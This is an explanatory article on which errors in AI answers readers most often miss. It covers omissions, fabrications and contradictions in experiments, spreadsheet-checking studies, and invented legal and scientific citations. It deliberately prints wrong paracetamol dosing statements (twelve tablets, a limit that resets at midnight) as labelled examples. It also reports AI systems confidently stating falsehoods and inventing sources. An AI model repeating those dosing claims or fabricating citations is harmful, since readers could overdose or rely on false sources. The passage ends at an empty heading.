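# Which Errors in AI Answers Do People Miss Most Often?

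## What kinds of error are there, and how do researchers tell whether a reader noticed one?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting the next likely word. Their answers are fluent and read much the same whether they are right or wrong. Newer models make far fewer mistakes than older ones. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) gave several current models 2,000 questions that people had asked ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and the share of replies that an AI annotator marked as failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Readers still miss some of the remaining mistakes.

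Studying which errors people miss in AI answers is difficult because researchers classify errors differently, often using the same name for different kinds, and mean different things by "noticing" an error.

### The kinds of error

Most of the errors researchers have tested fall into four kinds. A fabrication is something the AI made up, such as an event, quotation or source that does not exist. A factual slip is a wrong number, date, name or other detail in an otherwise correct statement. An omission is a missing caveat, condition or step without which the answer misleads. Flawed reasoning is an argument whose steps appear to support its conclusion but do not. Experiments often include a fifth kind, contradiction, in which two statements in one answer cannot both be true.

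Take a question about the adult dose of paracetamol, the painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen. A correct short answer, checked against the NHS's *Paracetamol for adults*, which Britain's National Health Service last reviewed in March 2026, could read like this:

> Adults can take one or two 500mg paracetamol tablets at a time, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in any 24 hours. They should not combine them with other medicines that contain paracetamol, such as some cold and flu remedies. Adults who weigh less than 50kg should ask a pharmacist first, because they may need a lower dose.

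Each row below changes that answer in one place, and every one of the four versions is wrong.

| Kind of error | WRONG version (do not follow) | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds: "The Northgate trial of 2018, with 3,100 adults, confirmed that this dose is safe." | The trial is an invention, made up for this example. |
| Factual slip | "…take no more than twelve tablets in any 24 hours." | The maximum is eight. |
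| Omission | The sentence about other medicines is missing. | A reader with a cold may take paracetamol twice over without knowing it. |
| Flawed reasoning | Adds: "Since this is a daily limit, it starts again at midnight." | The limit covers any 24 hours, so last evening's tablets still count. |

The false inference in the last row can do as much damage as the wrong number. The UK product information in *Paracetamol 500mg capsule shaped tablets*, from emc (the electronic medicines compendium), sets the limit at eight tablets "in any 24 hours". Someone who believed the count restarted at midnight could take two tablets at 10 in the morning, at 2, 6 and 10 in the evening, and again at 2 and 6 the next morning. That makes twelve tablets, or 6 grams, in 20 hours. According to the same product information, 5 grams can be enough to damage the liver of a person with risk factors such as regular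 heavy drinking. The omission is less visible but can also take someone over the limit. *Paracetamol*, from Ireland's health service (the HSE), lists cough and cold medicines and the painkiller co-codamol among the products to watch for. A reader of the shortened answer could add one of these to eight tablets without breaking any instruction in it. The answer would contain a contradiction if it gave the maximum as eight tablets near the top and ten near the bottom.

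These kinds of error can overlap. Removing only "500mg" from the correct answer makes it false for anyone with 1g tablets, for which the NHS allows one at a time and four in 24 hours. This is both an omission and a factual error, because the writer left out a condition and the reader gets a wrong number. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a more harmful example from programming, in which a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database loses the condition about inactivity, so it still runs but deletes every account.

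What counts as an omission also depends on who is asking. The correct answer above leaves out the NHS's advice that paracetamol may not suit people with a kidney or liver condition. That advice hardly matters to a healthy adult with a headache, but it is the most important thing the answer could have told someone with liver disease.

Research papers also classify errors differently. In *Critical or Compliant?*, an experiment that compares omissions, contradictions and hallucinations, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) count skipped steps in an argument as omissions and conclusions that do not follow from earlier steps as contradictions. Flawed reasoning, in the sense used above, therefore falls into two of their categories. The meaning of "hallucination" varies even more. Park, Deng and colleagues use it for details with no basis in the material that the AI received. Shao (2025), in *New sources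 of inaccuracy?*, uses it for plausible output with either fabricated or merely inaccurate content, while Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, lists incorrect facts and fabricated entities separately. A single figure for missed "hallucinations" may therefore include both the Northgate trial and the twelve tablets, which a reader would have to catch in quite different ways.

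### Where a clue can come from

A reader can notice an error by using the text itself, their own memory, or an outside source such as a package leaflet. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make similar distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle wrong answers from chatbots. They say that readers can begin to doubt a response because it is inconsistent, makes an implausible claim, or conflicts with what they already know, and can then check it against another source. They add that readers can also be alerted by knowing that numbers, citations and medical guidance are wrong more often than other content. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the studies they reviewed tested it by varying the type of content.

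Readers can spot a contradiction from the text alone. They don't need to know pharmacology to see that eight and ten can't both be the maximum, but they do need to remember the first number when they reach the second.

Whether a reader can spot flawed reasoning from the answer alone depends on the wording. The midnight claim is near the phrase "any 24 hours", so a careful reader can see that the two conflict. If the answer had given the limit as eight tablets "a day", the reader would have to know the rule or look it up.

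Nothing in the text shows that the maximum is wrong. It even looks right, because two tablets every four hours comes to exactly twelve a day. A reader can catch the error by remembering that the correct maximum is eight or by checking the packet.

Readers can rarely recognize the invented trial from memory, because hardly anyone knows the medical literature well enough to be sure that a trial is missing from it. An outside search can help, but if it finds nothing, either the trial may not exist or the search may have been poor. Checking is easier when the reader has the source material at hand. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants saw each piece of AI reasoning next to the picture and short scenario it was about, so they could compare an invented detail with the original on the same page.

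An omission leaves the reader no odd sentence to doubt and no name to search for. Readers notice one only if they already know what belongs in the answer or come across the missing information while checking something else, for example by opening the NHS page to confirm the number eight and reading on. We would therefore expect people to miss omissions more often than other errors, but only experiments can show whether they do.

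### Four ways to measure noticing

The most direct method is to plant an error and ask readers to flag it. Researchers change one thing in a sound answer and record the change, so they know what readers should notice. This works only if the change really makes the answer wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model corrupt existing replies, then checked a sample by hand. They found that 92.2% of the altered replies to hard technical questions were actually wrong, but only 59.4% of those to creative-writing requests were. Readers who didn't flag the rest of the creative replies would not have missed an error. (The study was about user feedback to models and didn't ask readers to find errors, but the same problem applies.) Park and colleagues altered passages of reasoning, and two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases.

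Park's team showed each of 800 crowd workers one item and asked, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" The workers answered yes or no. A yes does not prove that the worker found the planted error, since another sentence may have bothered them. A no is also ambiguous, at least for omissions, because a reader could notice that something was missing but not consider the gap a factual or logical error.

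A deeper problem with asking readers whether a text contains an error is that the question prompts them to look for one. People rarely stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, as Blanchard and colleagues note from research on deception, and people who use a chatbot are usually trying to get a task done. Once asked, they go back over a text that they might otherwise have skimmed and believed. Park and colleagues describe their yes-or-no question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny under conditions close to ordinary use, which seems generous. Their participants called 15.5% of the sound items faulty. Some may have had honest objections, since the items were moral judgments, on which people differ, but the question probably created some of the suspicion it was meant to measure. Participants also answered it before the questions about agreement and trust, so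 it may have influenced those answers as well.

Detection rates from such experiments are therefore likely to overstate how often readers notice errors. They could also be too low, because a crowd worker with nothing at stake may read less carefully than someone about to take the tablets.

A second method leaves out the question and looks at what people do. The researcher gives participants a wrong AI answer, has them make a decision or answer a quiz, and counts how often their final choice matches the AI's mistake. This measures reliance, which means acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own, whether or not one has judged it. Reliance is closer to the harm people worry about, and it is by far the most common measure. Blanchard and colleagues compiled a table of 18 studies, all of which examine reliance. Six also examine whether people checked the answer, and two also examine whether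 people doubted it.

Whether people rely on an answer is a poor measure of whether they noticed an error in it, though. A person can doubt an answer and still follow it, or reject a wrong answer out of general distrust without having spotted the error. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Liu and colleagues used a chatbot to give 77 people plausible misinformation. One habit of the participants who relied on the chatbot too much was to accept the misinformation despite hesitating over it. Following the AI isn't always careless, either. The signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that when the AI is more accurate than the person, leaning towards accepting its advice gives better results overall, even though the person accepts some bad advice.

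Researchers can also hand people a flawed draft and see what they change. Ashktorab and colleagues, another team in the Blanchard review, recorded whether participants copied, extended, edited or corrected AI text that contained hallucinated material. Unlike a yes or a reliance score, an edit shows where in the text the person acted. If a participant changes "twelve" to "eight", there is little doubt about what they noticed. If "twelve" stays, they may have missed the error, noticed it but not known the right figure, or thought correcting it was somebody else's job. Participants can also remove an error without noticing it, for example by deleting the fabricated sentence about the Northgate trial because the draft was too long.

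The last measure counts complaints in real chats, so it needs no experiment. Potts and Sudhof took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats, and had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. The model marked 62,557 as containing some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong in 79% of these; 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed. The great advantage of such data is that nobody had asked these users to evaluate anything.

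The 79% is the share of failures that users didn't visibly object to, not the share of errors they missed. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so a user who noticed a mistake and left can't be distinguished from one who believed the answer. When Potts and Sudhof counted only longer conversations, the silent share fell to 50%. Their failures also include replies that misread what the user wanted, which is different from stating something false. They report that most of the remaining failures with newer models are still invisible, but no user saw those replies, so none could have complained.

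Counting complaints also overestimates the number of errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, a preference the user had not stated. The recipe contained no error. The team used a model to sort negative feedback from real chats, and the model classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

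### Separating sharp readers from suspicious ones

Suppose a study plants errors in some answers, and readers flag 70% of those flawed answers. That percentage is the detection rate. On its own, it shows little about how well readers can tell flawed answers from sound ones, since a reader who flags every answer has a detection rate of 100%. Researchers also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers that readers wrongly flag.

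Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who supervise AI, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The z function converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve centered at zero. The position is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and that percentage of the area under the curve lies to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is roughly 1, and z(16%) is roughly −1.

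Now take two groups of readers, with invented numbers. Each group reads 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones.

| | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.8 |
| Group B | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.8 |

Both groups detected 70% of the flawed answers, but Group A is much better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Group B reached 70% partly by flagging answers too readily, including sound ones. A third group that flagged 70% of each kind would have a d′ of zero, meaning its members could not distinguish flawed answers from sound ones any better than by flagging at random.

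In the theory behind the formula, flawed answers arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, though the amount varies within each group. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d′ as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A separate measure, the criterion, is how much suspicion a reader needs before flagging an answer. A question such as "is there an error?" can lower the criterion, which raises the detection rate without making readers better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement in research on AI-assisted decisions do not show whether a system's design has shifted the criterion.

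The correction matters most when comparing separate experiments, because their questions differ and so does how suspicious their readers are. If a single experiment compares every kind of error with the same error-free answers, the false-alarm rate is the same for each kind, so d′ ranks them in the same order as detection rates do. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies equally around both averages, and it breaks down at rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. In practice, few researchers report d′. Of the 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues, only one, a quiz experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, has sensitivity listed among its outcomes.

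## Which kinds are missed more when they are compared directly?

In the most direct comparison, an experiment by Park and colleagues, readers missed about 61% of the omissions, 34% of the fabrications and 31% of the contradictions. Studies of people who check spreadsheets and calculations mostly found the same pattern, with one clear exception.

### The experiment

Park and colleagues chose 400 scenes from MORALISE, a collection of everyday scenes. Each scene has a picture, a short description and a label recording whether most people found the conduct acceptable. The team had GPT-4 write step-by-step explanations for these scenes that ended in a moral verdict. Some verdicts agreed with the label, while others contradicted it even though the steps leading to them were sound.

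The team then had an AI model rate how heavily the verdict depended on each sentence, and planted errors in the important ones. For an omission, they removed one of these sentences and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote one to contradict an earlier sentence. For a fabrication, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

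In an invented example, a man at an office fridge is eating a sandwich with a colleague's name on it. A sound explanation might be that the sandwich belongs to a colleague, nothing suggests the man asked for it, and taking food without asking is wrong. Removing the middle step creates an omission. Adding later that the sandwich is his own creates a contradiction. A fabricated detail could be that the colleague is watching from the doorway.

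Each of the 800 participants, all crowd workers in the United States, saw one scene with one explanation. They were randomly assigned to eight groups of about 100 people, which differed in whether the explanation was sound or contained one of the three errors, and in whether its verdict agreed with the label. After saying whether the reasoning contained an error, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict. They also rated whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

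| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | d′ | Readers who missed the error and relied heavily on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 14.5% |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 | 13.0% |

The d′ values come from putting the percentages into the signal detection formula. For omissions, d′ = z(39.4%) − z(15.5%) = −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75. According to the theory behind the formula, a reader comparing a sound explanation with one that has an omission would find the flawed one more suspicious about 70% of the time. For the other two kinds of error, the figure would be about 85%. Guessing would give 50%.

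These d′ values are approximations for the group. Each person judged only one explanation, so d′ can't be calculated for individuals, and the formula treats hundreds of people with different levels of suspicion as one reader.

About 200 people saw each kind of error. With groups that size, the gap between omissions and the other two kinds is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.7-point gap between contradictions and fabrications could be. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to rank either of those two above the other.

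The last column counts people who saw no error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5 out of 7. This happened about twice as often with omissions as with the other errors, mainly because more people missed them. People who missed an omission were no more likely to give such a rating than people who missed a contradiction (about 45% compared with 47%), and the figure for missed fabrications was about 39%.

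The exact size of this gap is uncertain. An appendix to the revised paper gives the omission figure as 42% when the verdict agreed with the label and 35% when it didn't, which can't average to 27.5%. The appendix figures for contradictions and fabrications are between 9% and 14%, so omissions are still the worst. "Reliance" also overstates what these ratings measure, since nobody in the experiment had to act on the answer.

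### Agreeing with the verdict

Participants reported far fewer errors when the verdict matched the majority view.

| Explanation | Reported an error, verdict agreed with the label | d′ | Reported an error, verdict went against the label | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | | 27% | |
| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Fabrication | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

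People caught 82% of contradictions under an unpopular verdict and 55% under a popular one, but they also found fault with 27% of the sound explanations under an unpopular verdict, compared with 4% under a popular one. Measured by d′, which takes these false alarms into account, they were slightly worse at telling good reasoning from bad when they disliked the verdict. An unpopular verdict seems to have made them more suspicious in general, perhaps because some treated a conclusion they rejected as proof that the reasoning was faulty. The d′ values in the first half of the table are rough, because 4% of 100 people is four people. Omissions had the lowest detection rate and the lowest d′ under both kinds of verdict.

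Park and colleagues also report that people who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error, with a correlation of −0.29. For trust, the correlation was −0.45. These correlations alone don't show which came first, since someone who spots a bad step has a good reason to reject the verdict. The comparison in the table is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned a verdict. It shows that the conclusion affected how they judged the reasoning.

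Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). People who read a sound explanation rated their trust in the system at 4.45 out of 7 when its verdict was popular and 1.97 when it was not. When the verdict was popular but the explanation was missing a step, trust was still 3.72. Readers who judge an AI system by whether they like its answers will therefore tend to trust flawed reasoning for a popular conclusion more than sound reasoning for an unpopular one.

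### Confident wording

The experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded. GPT-4 added words such as "definitely" and "clear" to some and "might" and "perhaps" to others. It was told not to change the content, and the length hardly changed. In the first version of the paper, confident wording reduced the share of people who reported an error from 38.3% to 31.2% when the verdict agreed with the label, and from 62.3% to 52.0% when it did not. Cautious wording made almost no difference (36.4% and 61.5%). Participants' agreement and trust barely changed with either kind of wording.

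The averages for each tone don't establish Park and colleagues' conclusion that a confident tone suppresses error detection, though it may be right. Park and colleagues describe these figures as averages over the three kinds of error, but they are too low for that. With a popular verdict, the detection rates for omissions, contradictions and fabrications average 46%, while the three tone figures average 35%. The tone figures fit only if they also include sound explanations. Some of the drop under a confident tone could then come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

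The breakdown by kind of error partly answers this objection, because readers missed more errors of every kind when the wording was confident. Detection fell by up to 10 points, with the largest drop for omissions. The paper doesn't give a separate false-alarm rate for each tone, so it is unclear whether readers became worse at telling sound explanations from flawed ones or just less willing to object to anything.

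### How common are omissions?

If omissions are the hardest errors to notice, it matters how often AI models make them. Park and colleagues had six models explain 200 scenes and used GPT-4 to label the errors. Omissions were the most common error among the commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), at 36–42%. The open models, whose files anyone can download, produced more fabrications and contradictions, at 25–41%. In the revised paper, the team repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found omissions in 56–68% of the explanations.

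That last figure is hard to believe. When the team tested how much the wording of the request mattered, they found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations. Even 23% could be too high, because an AI judge following their labeling instructions also reported errors in 20% of the explanations that people had checked and found sound. Current models do seem to leave out steps, but we can't tell how often from these numbers.

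### Would another experiment give the same order?

The most serious doubt concerns what Park and colleagues counted as an omission. People often leave obvious steps unsaid, and most readers would fill in the one missing from the sandwich example without thinking. A participant could reasonably have answered that the reasoning contained no error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the missing steps "too obvious to mention". They repeated the analysis without the borderline omissions, and omissions were still a strong predictor of misplaced trust. An automatic measure of missing steps also showed a large change after the deletions. Neither check shows that a reasonable person would call the remaining gaps errors.

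The question's wording also suited the other two kinds better, since "factual or logical error" describes a contradiction much better than a gap. For both reasons, 39.4% probably underestimates how many people noticed that something was missing.

On the other hand, the omissions in this experiment were missing steps in an argument, and participants could still see and judge the argument's conclusion. An omission in practical advice is often a missing warning, like the one about cold remedies in the paracetamol example. Readers might notice a missing warning even less often than Park's participants noticed a missing step, but the experiment didn't test warnings.

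Fabrications had the opposite problem, because participants could check them against the picture. The 66.3% therefore does not measure how often people catch made-up sources.

Contradictions were also easier to notice because the two conflicting statements appeared in one short explanation. The subject was easy too. Anyone can have a view on whether it is wrong to eat a colleague's sandwich, but many readers know too little about tax or kidney disease to question an answer. The experiment also had no separate category for factual errors such as a wrong number or date, so it can't be used to rank them against the other kinds.

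### People who check spreadsheets and calculations

Researchers have studied for decades how people check spreadsheets, and their experiments avoid some of these problems. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets for errors. On average, they found 60% of the errors. Park's participants found a similar share, 58% on average across the three kinds of error, although the tasks differed.

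Panko warns that omissions are especially dangerous because people rarely detect them. He gives no figure for this and relies on older research into human error. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), he reports that his own limited test found different detection rates for typing mistakes, faulty logic and omissions. These correspond loosely to factual slips, flawed reasoning and omissions in AI answers.

Panko (2008) summarizes a 1984 study by Allwood in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*. Allwood observed students as they solved mathematical problems and recorded which of their own errors they caught. The students made 327 errors.

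| What went wrong | Share the students caught |
|---|---|
| Carrying out a step, such as a miscalculation | 83% |
| Choosing the method of solution | 48% |
| Higher-level mathematics | 25% |
| Skipping a step | 0% |

Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors the students made but 29% of those that remained at the end. The students caught errors without being asked whether their work contained any, so the prompting problem in Park's experiment doesn't arise here.

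The order matches Park's, and the result for omissions is even more extreme. But there were only about 30 skipped steps, and the students were checking their own work. Someone who leaves out a step because they don't know it is needed won't notice that it is missing when they check, whereas a person reading an AI answer might know about the step. Allwood's figures also suggest that people overlook a wrong method much more often than a wrong calculation, which Park's experiment could not show.

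*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) found a similar but smaller difference among people who checked someone else's work. Business students had made spreadsheets forecasting a company's income. Other students each inspected one, knowing only that it might or might not be correct. They had to identify the faulty cell, describe the error and say how they would fix it, so they could not succeed just by guessing that there was an error.

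The inspectors found 54 of the 97 errors. They caught 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right idea but entered it wrongly, and 48% of planning errors, where the idea itself was wrong. Aurigemma and Panko suggest that planning errors are harder to find because they may leave no trace on the spreadsheet. But the material contained only 16 execution errors, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper also gives two different numbers of inspectors, 44 and 33.

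The study deliberately used errors that nobody had planted. Aurigemma and Panko point out that people who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define and may not think of others that occur naturally. Software engineering researchers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program, but the estimates worked only for errors that were easy to find. Park's experiment may have the same limitation, because a model created each kind of error by following a recipe. Real mistakes in AI answers could be subtler than the three kinds it used.

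The exception to the usual order is a 2004 experiment by Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko also describe. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, who averaged nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience, to find them. The error they caught most often, 58% of the time, was a formula that left out a variable. They caught a typing error in the data only 32% of the time and a number stored as text 15% of the time.

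One omission in one spreadsheet is weak but still useful evidence, and Aurigemma and Panko note that Anderson planted few errors in which necessary logic was missing altogether. The missing variable probably had its own labeled cell elsewhere on the sheet, so a careful inspector could see that the formula never used it. A mistyped number can't be checked this way unless somebody kept the original records. If that explanation is right, catching an error depends mostly on having something at hand to compare it with, as Park's participants did for contradictions and fabrications but not for omissions.

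### Failures that users let pass

Potts and Sudhof counted the failures in ChatGPT conversations that users did not visibly react to, and sorted them into patterns. Each of the three most common patterns included more failures than users openly objected to in total.

In the most common pattern, the user stopped writing even though the problem was unsolved. In another, the assistant answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, but plausibly enough that neither remarked on it. In the third, which is closest to the errors in the experiments, the assistant stated something wrong with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

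None of these patterns corresponds to a single kind of error. A confident wrong answer could contain a fabrication, a factual slip or flawed reasoning. An answer to the wrong question is in some ways like an omission, since it can be competent throughout and still lack what the user needed. Potts and Sudhof's instructions to the annotators include the example of a user who corrects a factual error but doesn't notice that the assistant has dropped one of their requirements. We would expect this from Park's results, but the example is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't count how often it happened.

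Contradictions may not always be easy to catch. In the logs, Potts and Sudhof found that confident wrong answers and contradictions occurred in the same conversations more often than chance would predict. They take this as a sign that users overlook contradictions when the assistant sounds confident. The contradictions they looked for were between separate replies, so users had to remember what the assistant had said earlier, perhaps several messages back, while Park's participants had both statements in front of them. The evidence is limited because contradictions were rare in the logs and the statistic behind this finding can exaggerate rare combinations.

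The type of work also made a difference. Open complaints were most strongly associated with software development, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to expert users and to the ease of checking code. When a program crashes, users learn that something is wrong even if they read the answer carelessly. Aurigemma and Panko contrast this with spreadsheets, where a mistake usually just produces a wrong number. Differences in complaint rates may therefore depend as much on how quickly a mistake causes trouble as on how well people read.

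All these counts depend on AI annotators. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while developing the categories, but Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels. It worked from a short summary of the tags that three models had attached to each conversation, without seeing the conversation again. On a sample of 10,000, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of decisions about whether and how a conversation had failed when both used these summaries. They agreed on only 86% when each worked from the conversations themselves. Some of the higher agreement is unsurprising, since both models were reading the same summary.

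Agreement between two models also can't reveal mistakes that both make. This is a particular concern for omissions, because Park and colleagues found that an AI checker misses most of them when asked only a general question about errors. If the annotators had the same weakness, the data will count some answers with a missing warning or step as successes.

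## How often do people catch invented facts and sources?

Park's participants, who had the original material to check against, caught about two-thirds of the fabrications. There is no comparable figure for invented sources. The evidence on them comes mostly from audits of the references in published papers and from documented cases in which lawyers, judges and scientific reviewers let them through. It shows that trained readers can miss them, but not how often they do.

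### Absurd claims and ordinary-looking ones

People may call a fabrication blatant because it is absurd or because it is entirely made up. Absurd claims are easier to catch. *New sources of inaccuracy?* reports that in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above search results, presented an April Fools' story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The AI was repeating somebody else's joke, so this isn't strictly a fabrication, but readers can reject the claim without looking anything up because they already know that insects don't power computers.

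An entirely made-up claim can look ordinary. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 false references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One lists a paper by four authors, "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras," on pages 1–5 of the proceedings of ICASSP 2023. ICASSP is a real signal processing conference and event cameras are real sensors, but the proceedings contain no such paper.

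Nothing in this reference looks wrong, since the names are believable and the title suits the conference. As with the invented paracetamol trial, memory is little help, so a reader has to search for the title or open the proceedings.

A quick check can make an invented reference look real. Another of Ansari's examples includes the number of a real preprint (a paper posted online, usually before peer review), but that preprint has a different title and different authors. Someone who follows the link and sees a scientific paper might stop checking. An invented reference can also turn up in a search because someone has already cited it. Ansari found one, supposedly about estimating depth from images, in the first version of an earlier paper, whose authors later corrected it. To confirm a reference, a reader has to find the source itself, not just a mention of it, and compare the title and authors.

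### Invented court decisions

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the federal court for the Central District of California, two law firms missed invented court decisions in their own brief. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle part of the case, found them and described what had happened in a May 2025 order. A lawyer at Ellis George had used AI tools to produce an outline for the brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who copied its legal research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The lawyers at K&L Gates didn't know that the outline came from AI, and they didn't ask.

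Wilner doesn't seem to have been suspicious either. The ABA Journal quotes him as saying that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the decisions and looked them up to learn more. He then found that they didn't exist. By his own account, he had almost included them in a judicial order. He caught them because he was curious, and a busier reader might not have looked them up.

About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, according to the parts of the order that the Latin Times quotes. Wilner said only that "at least two" of the cited decisions did not exist. The brief also contained false quotations. Some of the faulty citations may therefore have been factual slips, even though the case is famous for its invented decisions.

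In a Georgia divorce case, a husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases to stop the wife from reopening the divorce, and the trial court relied on two of them in its order against her. Freed (2025), in *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*, reports that the fake citations came to light during the appeal. Writing for the Court of Appeals of Georgia in *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) threw out the order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

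Legal databases make it fairly easy to confirm that a decision doesn't exist. The important difference between the two cases is that somebody checked in the California case before the court ruled.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Software can look up the references in thousands of conference papers, and people then check the ones it couldn't find. This produces counts of invented references as well as individual cases.

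The list Ansari used came from GPTZero, a Canadian company that makes AI-detection tools. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports that the company checked 4,841 papers. At least three reviewers had assessed each one. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that another conference had hired the company to check submissions. But researchers and conference organizers have found the same problem.

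In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem used their own software to check papers from four conferences. They counted works that don't exist and references with largely wrong author lists, but not ordinary mistakes such as a wrong year. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe searched 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, including EMNLP, and checked the suspicious references by hand. The program chairs of ACL, another of these conferences, checked the final versions of papers accepted for 2026.

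| Conference | Who checked | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero | 53 of 4,841 (1.1%) had at least one |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Russinovich and colleagues | Roughly 5% had at least two |
| EMNLP 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 154 of 4,167 (3.7%) had at least one |
| ACL 2026 | Program chairs | More than 100 accepted papers |

The two figures for NeurIPS differ widely, even though the higher one leaves out papers with a single false reference. This may be partly because GPTZero counted only references that a person had confirmed were false, while Russinovich and colleagues counted "likely" hallucinations. Sakai and colleagues, who describe their count as a minimum, found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

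These counts also mix fabrications with factual slips. Ansari classified 66 of the 100 NeurIPS references as completely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One mixture cited a real paper with the wrong conference and a partly wrong author list, which a reader could still have found. Only one person did the classification. The procedure gave each reference a primary and a secondary label, which guaranteed the finding Ansari emphasizes, that every reference combined at least two kinds of failure.

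### Did the reviewers fail to notice?

Two of the NeurIPS references were unfinished templates. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and ended with a note that the web address was still to come. Anyone who read that line would have noticed the problem, so most likely no reviewer read it. The median paper in Sakai's collection had 39 references, and Sakai and colleagues say that reviewers often have little time to assess papers on unfamiliar topics. Reviewers may never have seen some of the false references, because authors can add references after a conference accepts their paper.

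The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year. The instruction may do little if following it means looking up dozens of references for each paper. The board also suggested that false references may get in when an author gives an AI model a partial description of a paper they know and asks for a formatted reference. If so, the authors missed the error before the reviewers did, even though they were probably better able to recognize it.

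The ACL chairs say that reviewers caught many invented references, and that the conference rejected those submissions before it found about 100 other papers at the final check. The chairs didn't publish the number of papers that reviewers caught, so we can't estimate the reviewers' detection rate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) comes closest to giving a detection rate for science as a whole. Based on an audit of 111 million references, it estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 invented ones, and concludes that preprint sites and journals catch "only a fraction" of such errors, which could mean a twentieth or a half.

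Looking up references also produces false alarms. The organizers of ICLR (2026), the conference that GPTZero said had hired it, used software to search for the references in submissions. It flagged some real papers, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organizers therefore rejected a flagged submission only after at least three people had examined it. In Sakai's study, only 295 of the 2,950 papers that the software flagged contained a false reference.

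### Government reports

Invented sources have also reached governments. According to Ansari, Deloitte Australia had to refund A$98,000 in 2025 because it had delivered a report to the Australian government without catching the fabricated citations in it. Ansari doesn't say who found the citations or how, so this case is weaker evidence of which checks work than the court cases are. Ansari also mentions the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, whose fabricated citations came to light only after publication.

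### What users say gives a fabrication away

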